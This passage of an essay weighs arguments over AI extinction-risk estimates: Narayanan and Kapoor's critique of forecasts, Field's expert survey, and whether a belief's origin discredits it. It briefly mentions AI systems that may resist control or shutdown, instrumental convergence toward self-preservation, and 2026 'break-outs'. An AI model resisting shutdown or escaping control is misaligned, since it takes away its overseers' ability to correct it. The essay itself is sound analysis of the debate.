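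Other critics object to the lack of data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when an alignment lead gives a percentage, the public takes it for an expert measurement. Epidemiologists estimating the risks of Covid had earlier outbreaks and large populations to study, but nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction. Gold wants people to warn about AI without inventing a probability. But a warning of "serious risk" leaves the listener to guess whether it means one in ten or one in ten thousand. Shendruk calls the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes two academics who made the fullest case against such numbers in 2024.

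### Narayanan and Kapoor's essay

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin by arguing that a government that restricts its citizens' freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation of that forecast. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting, and they think AI forecasts deserve the same treatment.

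They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past events, but they find no suitable reference class for extinction from AI. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory. For example, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people will build and govern AI.

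That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the written explanations were largely speculation. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

A good track record on other questions doesn't show that someone's estimate of a catastrophe's probability is sound, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under squared error, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

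They then give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high:

- **Selection.** People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.
- **Community.** Colleagues reinforce the belief, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Combining many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share.
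- **Erring on the safe side.** The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% to an event that happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster does best to report the higher end of her range.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Under the rule, she scores best by reporting the average, about 3.4%, or 34 times her middle value. But 3.4% is also her actual probability of the event, so the rule hasn't inflated anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards the average, but they suggest the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. Even if it is, someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average.

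Selection and community pressure plausibly raise people's estimates, but the essay doesn't measure by how much. It also sets aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, on the grounds that those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it is a poor way to estimate a probability, because a reader who sees only the upward biases will adjust the estimate too far down.

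One commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked whether those policies should also help if it is high. Governments that ignore the forecasts still have to judge the risk, because allowing development to continue also depends on some view of the danger.

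In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI development. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it. These are reasons about how likely a catastrophe is, which the earlier essay largely left out, and later events can count for or against them. In 2024 they wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction from AI. The break-outs of 2026 are at least relevant to whether people can keep control, though they don't provide a base rate for extinction.

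### A survey of the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical concepts.

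Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that anyone can switch off an AI that misbehaves. Others saw it as an agent that may resist control. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, which a person can consistently believe at the same time.

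The least worried people knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

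Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who find the subject implausible are also less likely to study it, so the same pattern would appear if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about selection. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The response rate was about 10%, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

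The survey also included a small test of whether alarming writing changes people's minds. Each person read one of four passages, including a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts' views depend on whatever last frightened them. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the test could have missed a modest effect, and people responded to statements rather than estimating probabilities.

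### Where a belief comes from

Many replies to Hubinger tried to explain why he and his colleagues believe what they do. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Others suspect a plan to raise share prices or win regulation that would shut out competitors.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave.

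This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong. The leaders' early warnings even fit the selection argument, since some people may have founded companies because they already feared AI.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A man terrified of cancer may be certain that a lump is malignant. His terror could explain his certainty, but only a biopsy can show whether he is right. To blame fear for Hubinger's estimate, a critic would first need evidence that fear raised it, such as Hubinger giving a higher probability when only the severity of the outcome changed. Even then, the true probability might be above 10%.

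The origin of a belief does matter when a listener relies on the speaker's authority. Suppose she starts with a 2% estimate. She thinks insiders would sound the alarm 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 30% of the time if it were not. Hearing the alarm should raise her estimate to

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6%

If she then learns that these insiders would have sounded the alarm 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, their warning is not evidence of danger, and she should return to 2%. She has no reason to go below 2%, because learning this doesn't give her any evidence that the danger isn't real.

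Past false alarms have a similarly limited effect. Shendruk notes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, always wrongly. That is a good reason to distrust prophecy, but anyone alive to count the predictions was bound to find that they had all failed. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, from an earlier round of the argument with Pinker, Freitas-Groff (2018) accepted that many past predictions had been mistaken but replied that this can't justify dismissing every such worry. He thought there was a careful case for AI safety that did not depend on cognitive biases.

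People who give low estimates have motives too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by saying that critics accuse their work of leading to the destruction of the world. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI, and would have to reconsider that work if the critics were right. Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, founded an AI company. Someone with no money at stake may still find extinction too awful to think about, as Gowers did for a time, or fear looking foolish.

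A reader who discounts Hubinger's 10% because he works in AI safety should also discount LeCun's reassurance because he sells AI. She then has to judge the arguments themselves, such as those about whether anyone can align a superintelligence and what it could do without robots.
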